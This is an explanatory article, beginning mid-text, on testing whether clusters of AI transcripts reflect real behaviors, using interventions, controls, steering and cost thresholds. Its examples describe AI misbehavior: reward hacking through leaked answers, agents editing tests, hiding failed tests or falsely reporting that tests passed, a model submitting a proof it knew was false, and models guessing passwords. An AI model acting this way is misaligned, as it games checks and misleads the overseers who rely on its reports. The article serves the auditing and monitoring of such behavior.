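Comparing photographs that happen to have a cue with photographs that don't gives much weaker evidence than editing the cue out. Both models recognized horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. The tall, narrow outline of a horse jumping toward the camera may have helped the network instead. Editing out only the hurdles would distinguish between the two explanations.

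Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the network's other suspicious cue, the padding around aeroplane photographs, more extensively. They replaced the usual padding, which copies the pixels at the picture's edge, with five alternatives. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, followed by a random plain color and then plain sky blue. On photographs of other things, a suitable plain color raised the score, while noise, mirrored image content and cropping lowered it.

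Varying the cue like this rules out more explanations than removing it. If the network just did badly with unfamiliar borders, plain borders would not have raised the aeroplane score for other objects. Plain strips above and below the picture also raised the score more than strips at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned the color from photographs of the sky.

### Turning a name into a prediction

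The same test works for any cluster whose name mentions a cue:

1. Write down which cue the name implies, which output it should affect and in which direction.
2. Change only that cue in new inputs. Add it where it is absent, remove it where it is present, or vary its amount.
3. Make a control change of about the same size that leaves the cue alone.
4. Run the model on all the versions and compare the changes in its output.

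Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each with one digit colored, and the results show why the third step is necessary. When the researchers colored every test image, accuracy fell in all ten networks from 98–99% on ordinary digits. The mistakes of the network trained with colored twos did not concentrate on "two", so its accuracy probably fell just because the color made the images unfamiliar. The networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 did tend to answer with the digit that had been colored in training, as expected if they used the strategy. Testing each network with a color absent from its training images would have been a good control.

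Anders and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a cue as

$$S = \text{average of } \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert ,$$

where $x$ is an input without the cue, $h(x)$ is the same input with the cue added, and $f$ is the model's output. $S$ measures the size of the change and ignores its direction, so an unfamiliar color would also give a positive value. It's better to choose one output, keep the sign and subtract the effect of a control change $c$:

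$$\text{effect} = \text{average of } [f(h(x)) - f(x)] - \text{average of } [f(c(x)) - f(x)] .$$

They note that adding a cue is often easier than removing it, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

Suppose an auditor tests the description "stops early after slow tests" on 100 new tasks. The agent stops early in 12 of them. When the auditor adds a delay to the tests without making the logs longer, the agent stops early in 30. When the auditor adds the same delay to package installation instead, the agent stops early in 28. Slow tests therefore raise the rate by only 2 percentage points more than slow installation does, so "stops early after any long delay" is the better description.

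Now suppose the slow installation had produced only 16 early stops, with 12 tasks stopping early in both versions, 18 only with slow tests and 4 only with slow installation. If the location of the delay made no difference, each of the 22 tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to have stopped early in either version. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would then happen about 0.4% of the time, so the auditor would have good evidence that the tests matter.

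### Do language models group mathematics by method?

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering, naming and an intervention. It tests whether a model's internal activity while it solves a problem depends more on the topic, such as algebra, or on the method, such as working through every case.

Eight open-weight models each solved the same 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers then ran each model over its own solutions again and recorded every component's activity, as well as that activity multiplied by a measure of how strongly the component's weights affected the model's prediction of the solution text. They averaged these values over each solution to get one list of numbers per problem, then used k-means to cluster the lists separately for each model and source. This produced 40 partitions with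 225 clusters in total.

All 40 partitions had a higher silhouette than each of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. This is weak evidence, because k-means produces higher silhouettes than random assignment even on data with no groups. The silhouettes ranged from 0.12 to 0.32. The researchers tried only values of $k$ from 5 to 12, and on one source of competition problems all eight models got 5, the lowest value tried, so a smaller $k$ might have scored higher.

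Next, two language models judged whether each cluster had a coherent method. Each judge read the five solutions nearest the cluster's center and had to name a specific method that at least four of the solutions followed. Repeating the topic did not count. Claude Opus 4.7 found 82% of the clusters coherent and GPT-5.4 found 77%. For 80 control bundles, each with five random solutions from other clusters of the same model and source, they found 6% and 11% coherent, respectively.

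The difference is large, but the judges read only central members of the clusters, so a fairer control would be a random solution with its four nearest neighbors. They also judged the solutions by their text, so their verdicts show that the central solutions share a written method but not that the model groups its computations by method.

Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the solutions by word frequency to check whether the text alone would give the same clusters. A single topic accounted for more than 70% of the solutions in 82% of the text clusters, compared with 37% of the activation clusters. The activation clusters therefore don't simply reflect vocabulary. But this doesn't show that they group solutions by method, since random clusters would also mix topics. The researchers report no judges' scores for the text clusters, so it remains unclear whether clustering by activations identifies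 methods better than clustering by word frequency.

### What happened when the researchers asked for another method

The third test used 50 of the problems, each with its original prompt, two paraphrases and several prompts asking for different valid methods. The researchers measured how often a problem's method prompts landed in at least two clusters, and how often a paraphrase stayed in the same cluster as the original. The last column of the table roughly estimates how often the method prompts would land in at least two clusters if they had no more effect than a paraphrase.

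| Model | Method prompts land apart | Paraphrases stay | Landing apart expected from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 72% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 84% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 78% | 27% |
| Ministral-8B | 94% | 82% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 68% | 76% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 70% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 78% | 72% | 35% |

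The last column is needed because the two measures are not directly comparable. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its method prompts land in different clusters, so each extra prompt makes a shift more likely. Suppose every prompt lands in the problem's usual cluster with probability $q$ and otherwise in a different cluster each time. A paraphrase then matches the original with probability $q^2$. A problem counts as shifted with probability $1 - q^2$ if it has two method prompts and $1 - q^3$ if it has three. There were 130 method prompts, so the calculation assumes that 20 problems had two and 30 had three.

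Rewording could account for a third to a half of the shifts in several models, and nearly two thirds in Mistral-7B. But every model's shift rate is well above the rate expected from rewording alone, so asking for another method also had an effect.

The meaning of the effect is less clear, partly because the researchers clustered the 280 new solutions from scratch for each model. Nearly half of these solutions came from method prompts, so they helped determine the new clusters, which were not the ones the judges had read. The test shows that solutions by two methods often fall into different clusters, but not that asking for a case-by-case solution moves the model into a cluster named "works through every case", as we would expect from the name. With k-means, the researchers could have kept the old centers and assigned each new solution to the nearest one.

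A more serious problem is that asking for another method also changes the text of the solution. One method may need a page of equations and another a short list of cases. The activity measures are averages over the solution's tokens, so they could differ because of the symbols, length or layout rather than the method. Paraphrasing the question probably changes the solution too little to serve as a control.

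A control that changes the text just as much but keeps the method would settle this. The researchers could ask the model for the same method in full sentences, in a table, with different variable names or at twice the length, and check that these solutions differ from the original as much as the new-method solutions do. If the old clusters represent methods, the restyled solutions should stay in their original clusters, and the new-method solutions should move to the clusters named for those methods. If both kinds of solution move equally often, the clusters reflect how the solutions are written.

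### Placebo instructions

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) come closer to this test in *The Model Knows Another Way*. They clustered the activations from solutions by Qwen2.5 models and merged clusters with similar methods into seven candidate strategies. On a separate set of problems, they tried to bring out each strategy with example solutions or a short instruction. They compared these with the plain prompt and with placebo instructions of the same length and form that didn't specify the method.

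They kept the clusters fixed and measured whether solutions moved toward the right ones. For each cluster $k$ associated with strategy $z$, they calculated

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(k \mid \text{instruction for } z)}{P(k \mid \text{plain prompt})} .$$

If 8% of solutions land in a cluster with the plain prompt and 24% with the instruction, the lift is 3. Five of the seven candidates passed, including "backward reasoning" and "equation setup". The short instructions moved the solutions 88% as far as the examples did, while the placebos had almost no effect.

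The two failures are useful because both candidates had looked coherent when the researchers grouped them. An auditor who stopped at naming would have reported seven strategies. However, the placebos don't rule out writing style as an explanation for some of the movement. An instruction to define variables and set up equations changes how a solution begins, while a placebo may leave the text much as it was, and the activations came from the early and middle parts of the solutions.

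The five strategies also appear to be useful. Cui and colleagues used them in further training, then tested the model on problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. It solved 26% of them, compared with 19% after training with five generic instructions and 17% after standard training. This is a good reason to use the strategies, but an instruction can help without matching a distinct internal mechanism.

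### Steering the model from the inside

Changing activations instead of prompts avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can keep the text fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) did this in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* with Qwen3-8B, sampling 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions.

They described every answer in two ways. An embedding captured its meaning, and an attribution captured which internal features in the question supported it. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation in part of each layer. If $h_j$ is a feature's activity and $\ell$ is the answer's average logit, the score the model gives to each token before converting scores to probabilities, then the feature's attribution is

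$$a_j = h_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} .$$

Their algorithm chose clusters to minimize

$$H + \beta\,[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1 - \gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}] ,$$

where $H$ penalizes extra clusters and each $D$ measures how far the answers are from their cluster's center. A larger $\beta$ gives more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on meaning.

The clusters sometimes grouped answers by style rather than content. For the question of who sang "If God was one of us", the three broadest clusters differed in style. Answers in one named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, answers in another described a band at length, and answers in the third used little formatting. The singers named varied widely within each cluster.

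To steer the model toward a cluster, Cho and colleagues took the cluster's most central answer and picked the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They changed each feature's activity by

$$\Delta h_j = \epsilon \, h_j \, \text{sign}(a_j) .$$

At $\epsilon = 1$ this doubles the features that support the answer, and at $\epsilon = -1$ it switches them off. The researchers then measured how this changed the logits of a sample of answers from the cluster. The table gives the range of average results over nine combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

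| Where the features came from | Correlation between $\epsilon$ and the logit change | Logit change at $\epsilon = -1$ | Logit change at $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer of the cluster | 0.20 to 0.39 | −2.16 to −0.91 | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Random answer from the same cluster | 0.10 to 0.23 | −1.38 to −0.92 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Central answer of a cluster based on meaning alone | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.84 to 0.01 | −0.87 to −0.44 |

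The central answer's features worked best overall, and the features from meaning-only clusters did not steer the model in a consistent direction. But a correlation of 0.3 is modest, and because it is an average over clusters, it can hide failures. The average would also be 0.3 if 65% of clusters had a correlation of 1 and the other 35% had a correlation of −1. The share of clusters that moved in the predicted direction would be more informative.

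Cho and colleagues also describe two clusters in detail, using answers that had not supplied the features. In the first, where the answers said that a production company had provided funding, features from the central answer raised the logits by 0.598 on average, compared with 0.068 for features from a random answer. In the second, where the answers called something "not recognized", the corresponding changes were 0.239 and −0.011. These results are encouraging, but two chosen examples can't show how often steering carries over to other answers.

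Some of the overall effect follows from how the method works. For a small change, the answer that supplied the features should have its logit rise by

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} \Delta h_j = \epsilon \sum_j |a_j| ,$$

which is positive whenever $\epsilon$ is. Other answers in the cluster should respond similarly because the algorithm grouped answers with similar attributions. The same would happen if the attributions formed a continuum and the algorithm had simply cut it into pieces. Steering therefore supports the attributions more directly than it supports the boundaries between clusters.

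The prediction also fails for large increases. In one of the nine settings, $\epsilon = -0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ changed the logits by −0.17 and 0.19. Scaling these up tenfold predicts a change of about −1.7 from switching the features off and 1.9 from doubling them. The actual changes were −1.75 and 0.45, so doubling had only about a quarter of the predicted effect. Doubling may push the features beyond their normal range, which is a reason to give more weight to tests that switch them off.

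Measuring the other clusters for the same question would be a further control. Features that support a phrase common to all the answers, such as "the song was performed by", could raise the logits of every cluster. Subtracting the average change in the other clusters would show how much of the effect is specific to the target cluster.

### When several mechanisms produce the same behavior

Successful steering proves that changing certain features can change the output, but not that the model normally uses those features to produce the behavior, or that only those features can produce it. Cho and colleagues likewise caution that a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that the features are unique.

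Cues in the input raise the same issue. Imagine a classifier that answers "horse" if it detects either a horse or a tag:

| | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| **No horse** | Not a horse | Horse |
| **Clear horse** | Horse | Horse |

Removing the tag from a picture that clearly shows a horse doesn't change the classifier's answer, but adding it to a picture of a car does. An auditor who only removed the tag would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. Anders and colleagues point out that such cues normally appear beside genuine features of the object, so the model may not need them to answer correctly. The aeroplane padding is probably an example. Changing it affected the network's score, but Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not mainly depend on it to recognize aeroplanes.

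One mechanism inside a model can compensate for another in the same way. Suppose an agent leaves failed tests out of its final report in 100 transcripts, and an auditor suspects two groups of features, A and B. The agent still omits the failures in 94 of the 100 cases with only A switched off, and in 91 with only B switched off. Each group looks almost irrelevant, but with both switched off, the agent omits the failures in only 12. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected mechanisms have 1,023 combinations. The auditor also can't switch off a backup mechanism that nobody has found.

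Switching off a mechanism can also remove too much. One method that Anders and colleagues use finds a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates activations with the cue from those without it. It then replaces each activation $x$ by

$$x - v(v^\top x) + v(v^\top z) ,$$

where $z$ is the average activation without the cue. This sets the amount of the cue to a typical value for inputs that lack it. They acknowledge the strong assumption that everything else the model represents lies at right angles to $v$. If the direction for "slow tests" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for "long logs", the edit also removes $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variation along the "long logs" direction. The auditor can remove an unrelated direction with the same variance as a control, and check whether the model can still answer questions about the length of the logs.

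Finally, a single cluster can contain several mechanisms. If switching off a group of features stops the behavior in half of all runs, some transcripts may depend on those features while others don't, or every transcript may depend on them partly. Running each task 20 times with the features switched off can show which is true. If only some transcripts depend on the features, the behavior will disappear in nearly all the runs of some tasks and hardly any runs of the others. That would be a good reason to split the cluster, even if its transcripts look identical. If every transcript depends on them partly, the behavior will disappear in about half the runs of every task.

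## Deciding what the evidence allows

Few clusters pass every check, and auditors often have to act before they have run all the checks. How much evidence they need depends on how bad the consequences of acting would be if the cluster turned out to be false, and how easily they could undo the action.

| Action | Claims that must hold | Checks that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading more transcripts | None | Counts by date, source and task |
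| Adding a monitor | Naming | A judge sorting unseen transcripts by the name, and a hand check of what it flags |
| Reporting a behavior | Naming and recurrence | A test of the description on fresh data |
| Reporting distinct kinds of behavior | Naming, recurrence and separation | The same test, plus null data and resampling |
| Retraining the model | Naming, recurrence and strategy | An intervention with a control, and a new test after retraining |
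| Delaying a release | Naming and recurrence | Fresh data, or a few confirmed cases if the harm is severe |
| Approving a release | No claim about a cluster is enough | Planted clusters of the relevant sizes, and tests that don't involve clustering |

A monitor can be justified with little evidence because a useless one only wastes reviewing time until someone switches it off. It checks one transcript at a time, so the behavior doesn't need to form a separate group, and it works whatever causes the behavior. Retraining needs more evidence because it is harder to undo once later training builds on it, and a mistake about the cause can make it useless. For example, if an agent stops early because its context window is full, training it to wait for slow tests won't help.

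The more a finding claims, the more evidence it needs. "The agent edits tests in 4% of tasks" needs fresh data, while "the agent edits tests to avoid hard problems" also needs an intervention.

A team can end a delay at any time, but withdrawing a released model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Approving a release also depends on what the audit didn't find, so it requires evidence about how much the whole pipeline misses.

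### How many passing clusters are real

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate clusters are real, and a check has 80% power, so it passes 16 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also passes 4 of the 80 false clusters, and 16 of the 20 that pass (80%) are real. If its false-positive rate is 60%, it passes 48 false clusters, and only 16 of 64 (25%) are real. In general, with a share $\pi$ of real candidates, power $w$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$,

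$$\Pr(\text{real} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi w}{\pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha} .$$

A false-positive rate of 60% is realistic. In Pérez-Reche's simulations, choosing the number of clusters with the largest gap statistic found false clusters in uniform data about that often or more. Passing such a check raises the probability that a cluster is real only slightly above the auditor's initial 20%.

If a cluster also passes a second check with the same power and a 5% false-positive rate, the probability that it is real rises from 80% to 98%, but only if the two checks make mistakes independently. Two stability tests on the same embeddings tend to be wrong about the same clusters, so passing the second raises the probability much less.

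Auditors rarely know these rates, but they can estimate the false-positive rate by running the whole audit on null data and the power by planting clusters. They usually have to guess what share of candidates are real, so it's worth trying several values. If only 5% of candidates are real, 46% of those passing the stricter check are real.

AI agents can now run the whole analysis, and the auditor can measure their error rate in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane et al., 2026) had OpenAI's Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. Codex ran 100 times on each dataset and another 100 times on copies with shuffled columns. The runs included small changes, such as renamed columns or a leading remark in the question. For six datasets, the runs taken together did not support a "yes", although a single run might have given one. The agent's stated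 confidence did not reliably predict whether its answer would hold up when repeated.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

If a false alarm costs $F$ and a miss costs $M$, acting on a cluster is worthwhile when its probability of being real is above

$$\frac{F}{F + M} .$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. A cluster that passed only the poor check is then worth acting on, because it has a 25% chance of being real. So is a cluster that failed the good check, because 4 of the 80 clusters that fail it, or 5%, are real. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as it might be when retraining to remove a harmless habit risks damaging a useful skill, the threshold is 80%, and a cluster that passed the good check only just reaches it.

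The costs also affect how strict the check should be. Suppose a looser version catches 19 of the 20 real clusters but passes 48 false ones:

| Check | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 4 | 8 | 204 |
| Loose | 1 | 48 | 49 | 98 |

The loose check is better when a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes someone has time to deal with 48 false alarms. If they don't, they may overlook the real clusters mixed in with them.

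### Choosing training data by cluster

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used clusters to decide what a model should learn from. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for an answer without solving the task. In the math problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and the model learned to use it while writing plausible reasoning. The coding tasks had a similar loophole.

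The researchers computed a gradient for each response, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. They kept the part for small matrices added to five layers, compressed it to 1,024 numbers, and used k-means to sort the responses into two clusters. A language model acting as an expert judge then read the 16 responses nearest each cluster's center. They took the training data from the cluster with more solutions that appeared genuine.

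Because they knew the loophole, Wang and colleagues could check the judge. Their counterfactual test replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, and counted a response as genuine only if the model still got the answer right. The table shows the share of genuine responses at different points in training:

| Cluster | According to the judge | According to the counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Code, chosen | 94–100% | 55–59% |
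| Code, other | 0–16% | 9–10% |
| Math, chosen | 55–84% | 47–82% |
| Math, other | 31–44% | 5–36% |

On code, someone relying on the judge would have reported a cluster of genuine solutions, even though more than 40% of them depended on the hint. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge overestimates how many solutions are genuine. But the 16 central responses may also have been genuine more often than the rest of the cluster. They could check this by running the counterfactual test on those 16.

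The clusters were still useful, because choosing training data only requires one cluster to be better than the other. The judge picked the better cluster at every checkpoint, with little variation across four random seeds. The code model genuinely solved 19.6% of the test problems before further training, 23.3% after training on the selected responses, and 15.9% after training on random correct responses. In math, the figures were 30.5%, 37.1% and 32.0%. The advantage over random selection is roughly 2.2 standard errors for code (271 problems) and 1.6 for math (440 problems), so the code result is the stronger evidence.

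The method worked less well late in training. By the last math checkpoint in the table, over 90% of responses were hacks, and only 47% of the chosen cluster was genuine. Wang and colleagues blame clustering's tendency to favor groups of similar size. On a set of logic puzzles, a third group appeared, which k-means with two clusters couldn't represent.

In ordinary use nobody knows the loophole, so only the judge's figures would be available. Evaluating the retrained model on tasks from another source would be safer, because those tasks are unlikely to have the same loophole.

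When Hodoscope led Zhong and colleagues to the exploit in Commit0, they took the smaller step of telling the benchmark's maintainers. They had read no more than a dozen actions, which was enough for a bug report because the maintainers could confirm the exploit themselves.

The repair then served as an intervention. Four of the five affected models lost about 12.5 points, which is probably only two tasks, since all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth. The fifth lost the equivalent of five tasks and took 1,404 seconds instead of 376, which is hard to explain unless it had been copying before the repair.

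### Safety documents that use clusters

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used clusters to support a claim about the model's possible welfare. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing and found 1,382 in which the model showed signs of distress. Clio grouped these by apparent cause, and another Claude model named the groups. Anthropic concluded that the signs of distress had clear causes, most often repeated requests for harmful content.

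The section gives the sample size and each example cluster's share of the conversations. The smallest has 2.24%, or about 31 conversations. The section reports no null data, no resampling and no test of the names. One cluster's description includes the claim that the assistant "experienced significant distress", although Anthropic itself calls the distress apparent.

The clusters contain only conversations with signs of distress, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model showed no such signs after repeated harmful requests. In a separate experiment with 850 simulated users, the model was especially likely to end conversations involving harmful requests, which gives some indirect support. Anthropic describes its welfare assessments as limited evidence, and the clusters seem good enough for deciding what to study next.

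Anthropic also used Clio and Docent to review transcripts from the model's training. In one transcript, the model worked out that a theorem was false but submitted a plausible-looking proof anyway. That transcript is enough to show that the behavior occurs, whether or not any cluster is real, but it doesn't show how often.

Anthropic used other methods for two later system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had a language model summarize and score several hundred thousand training transcripts, and reported no sign of coherent goals unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not list clustering among the methods of its alignment assessment.

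The 2026 card has a good example of matching an action to the evidence. Reviewers reading transcripts by hand noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords at a login screen. Anthropic built new tasks with a login screen and no password, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess in every run. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training tasks and temporarily removed about half of them from future runs. Removing tasks is easy to reverse, so Anthropic didn't need to know the mechanism inside the model first.

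### Why finding no worrying cluster is weak evidence

The transcripts may not include the situations that bring out a behavior. On an older set of training tasks, Anthropic's classifier for misused credentials flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. The classifier counts only clear cases, but the older tasks also rarely presented a locked screen, which probably explains much of the difference between these rates and guessing in every run. Clustering those transcripts would probably not have revealed the behavior either.

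Transcripts can also be missing from the search. When Anthropic looked for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. It found a fourth incident there only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents. This result does not rule out other incidents, because a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 6% of the time.

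In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic notes that a model gets far fewer queries in testing than after release, so testing would probably miss a harmful action that the model took extremely rarely. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, a sample of 300,000 has a 5% chance of containing no cases, so even a perfect detector could miss the behavior. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 1,000 cases.

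Recovery rates from planted clusters show how much a clean result should count. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain behavior. If the pipeline finds 85% of planted behaviors of that size, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance is still 17%.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a team about to release a coding agent clusters 3,000 transcripts from 1,500 tasks and keeps another 3,000 transcripts from different tasks for testing. HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 5, returns 12 clusters and leaves 279 transcripts unclustered. Only 1 of 199 null datasets scores as well as the real data, so $p = 0.01$. The embeddings have some structure, but this test doesn't show which clusters are real.

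The team then runs a series of checks on each cluster and stops checking a cluster once it fails one. They count how many of its members come from one day or one code repository, repeat the clustering on random halves of the tasks, and have a judge use the cluster names to sort unseen transcripts into clusters. Five cluster descriptions remain to be tested on new tasks, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01.

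| Cluster | Size | Largest share from one day or repository | Mean Jaccard similarity | Balanced accuracy of name | New tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package download fails | 74 | 96% | | | | Out: one day's server outage |
| Rewrites the parser | 45 | 93% | | | | Out: one repository |
| Careful and thorough | 610 | 8% | 0.41 | | | Out: unstable |
| Mixed debugging styles | 520 | 11% | 0.38 | | | Out: unstable |
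| Gives long explanations | 450 | 9% | 0.52 | | | Out: unstable |
| Runs into an error | 300 | 12% | 0.81 | 62% | | Out: fits most outsiders |
| Prefers small edits | 240 | 10% | 0.77 | 58% | | Out: fits few members |
| Adds comments to old code | 130 | 14% | 0.79 | 84% | $p = 0.34$ | Out: no difference found |
| Stops early in large projects | 95 | 17% | 0.83 | 88% | $p = 0.06$ | Out: test again in the next audit |
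| Asks no questions when the user is impatient | 160 | 7% | 0.86 | 91% | $p = 0.002$ | Stays |
| Edits tests that contradict the instructions | 88 | 15% | 0.90 | 94% | $p < 0.001$ | Stays |
| Says tests passed without running them | 9 | 22% | 0.46 | 96% | 7 cases confirmed | Stays |

The team keeps the last cluster despite its low stability. Its nine members come from nine tasks, so half of the random half-samples contain too few of them to form a cluster. The team confirms the seven new cases by comparing the agent's final reports with its command logs.

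The team then runs interventions on the other two. It adds an impatient sentence to 200 new prompts, and the agent asks no questions in 128 of the tasks. With a neutral sentence of the same length, the agent asks none in 125. The impatient sentence makes almost no difference, so the team reports a correlation and makes no changes.

For the edited tests, the team uses 200 new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. The agent edits the tests in 46 of these tasks, but in only 5 when the team removes the contradiction. When the team instead makes a change of the same size that leaves the contradiction in place, the agent edits the tests in 44. The contradiction therefore affects whether the agent edits the tests, and the team has enough evidence to retrain.

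The false reports are too rare for an experiment like this, since 200 runs would produce about half a case on average. But at a rate of seven in 3,000, a million tasks would produce about 2,300 false reports, and a program that compares reports with logs takes few resources to run. The team therefore adds that program as a monitor without knowing what causes the false reports.

The team delays the release by two weeks to retrain the agent, which then edits the tests in 7 of another 200 contradictory tasks. The pipeline had found 17 of 20 planted behaviors when each had 40 examples, but only 4 of 20 when each had 8. The audit may therefore have missed other behaviors as rare as the false reports, so the team first releases the agent to a small group of customers who review every change it makes.

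### What a report should state

Outside reviewers often have only the document to go on. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, assessed how transparent and verifiable the system cards of three companies were, without evaluating the models. To let an outsider judge a finding based on clusters, a report should state at least:

- **The data:** how many transcripts and distinct tasks there were, where and when the auditor collected them, and what the auditor left out.
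- **The pipeline:** the embedding, any dimension reduction, the algorithm and its settings, and how many combinations the auditor tried.
- **Every cluster:** its size and outcome, including clusters that failed. When Anthropic shared clusters of usage data with partners, it gave a brief reason for each one it redacted or removed.
- **Null data and stability:** what the null data preserved, whether the whole pipeline ran on them, and a separate stability score for each cluster.
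- **The names:** who or what wrote them, which members it read, and how many unseen members and outsiders each name fits.
- **Fresh data:** how many descriptions the auditor tested, including those that failed, and the correction for testing several.
- **Interventions:** what the auditor changed, the control and the result, or a plain statement that nobody tested the cause.
- **AI analysts:** how many times any agent repeated the analysis, and how often it reported a finding on null data.
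- **Recovery rates:** the share of planted behaviors the pipeline found, by size and strength.
- **The decision:** the action taken, which of the four claims it depends on, and how the auditor weighed a miss against a false alarm.
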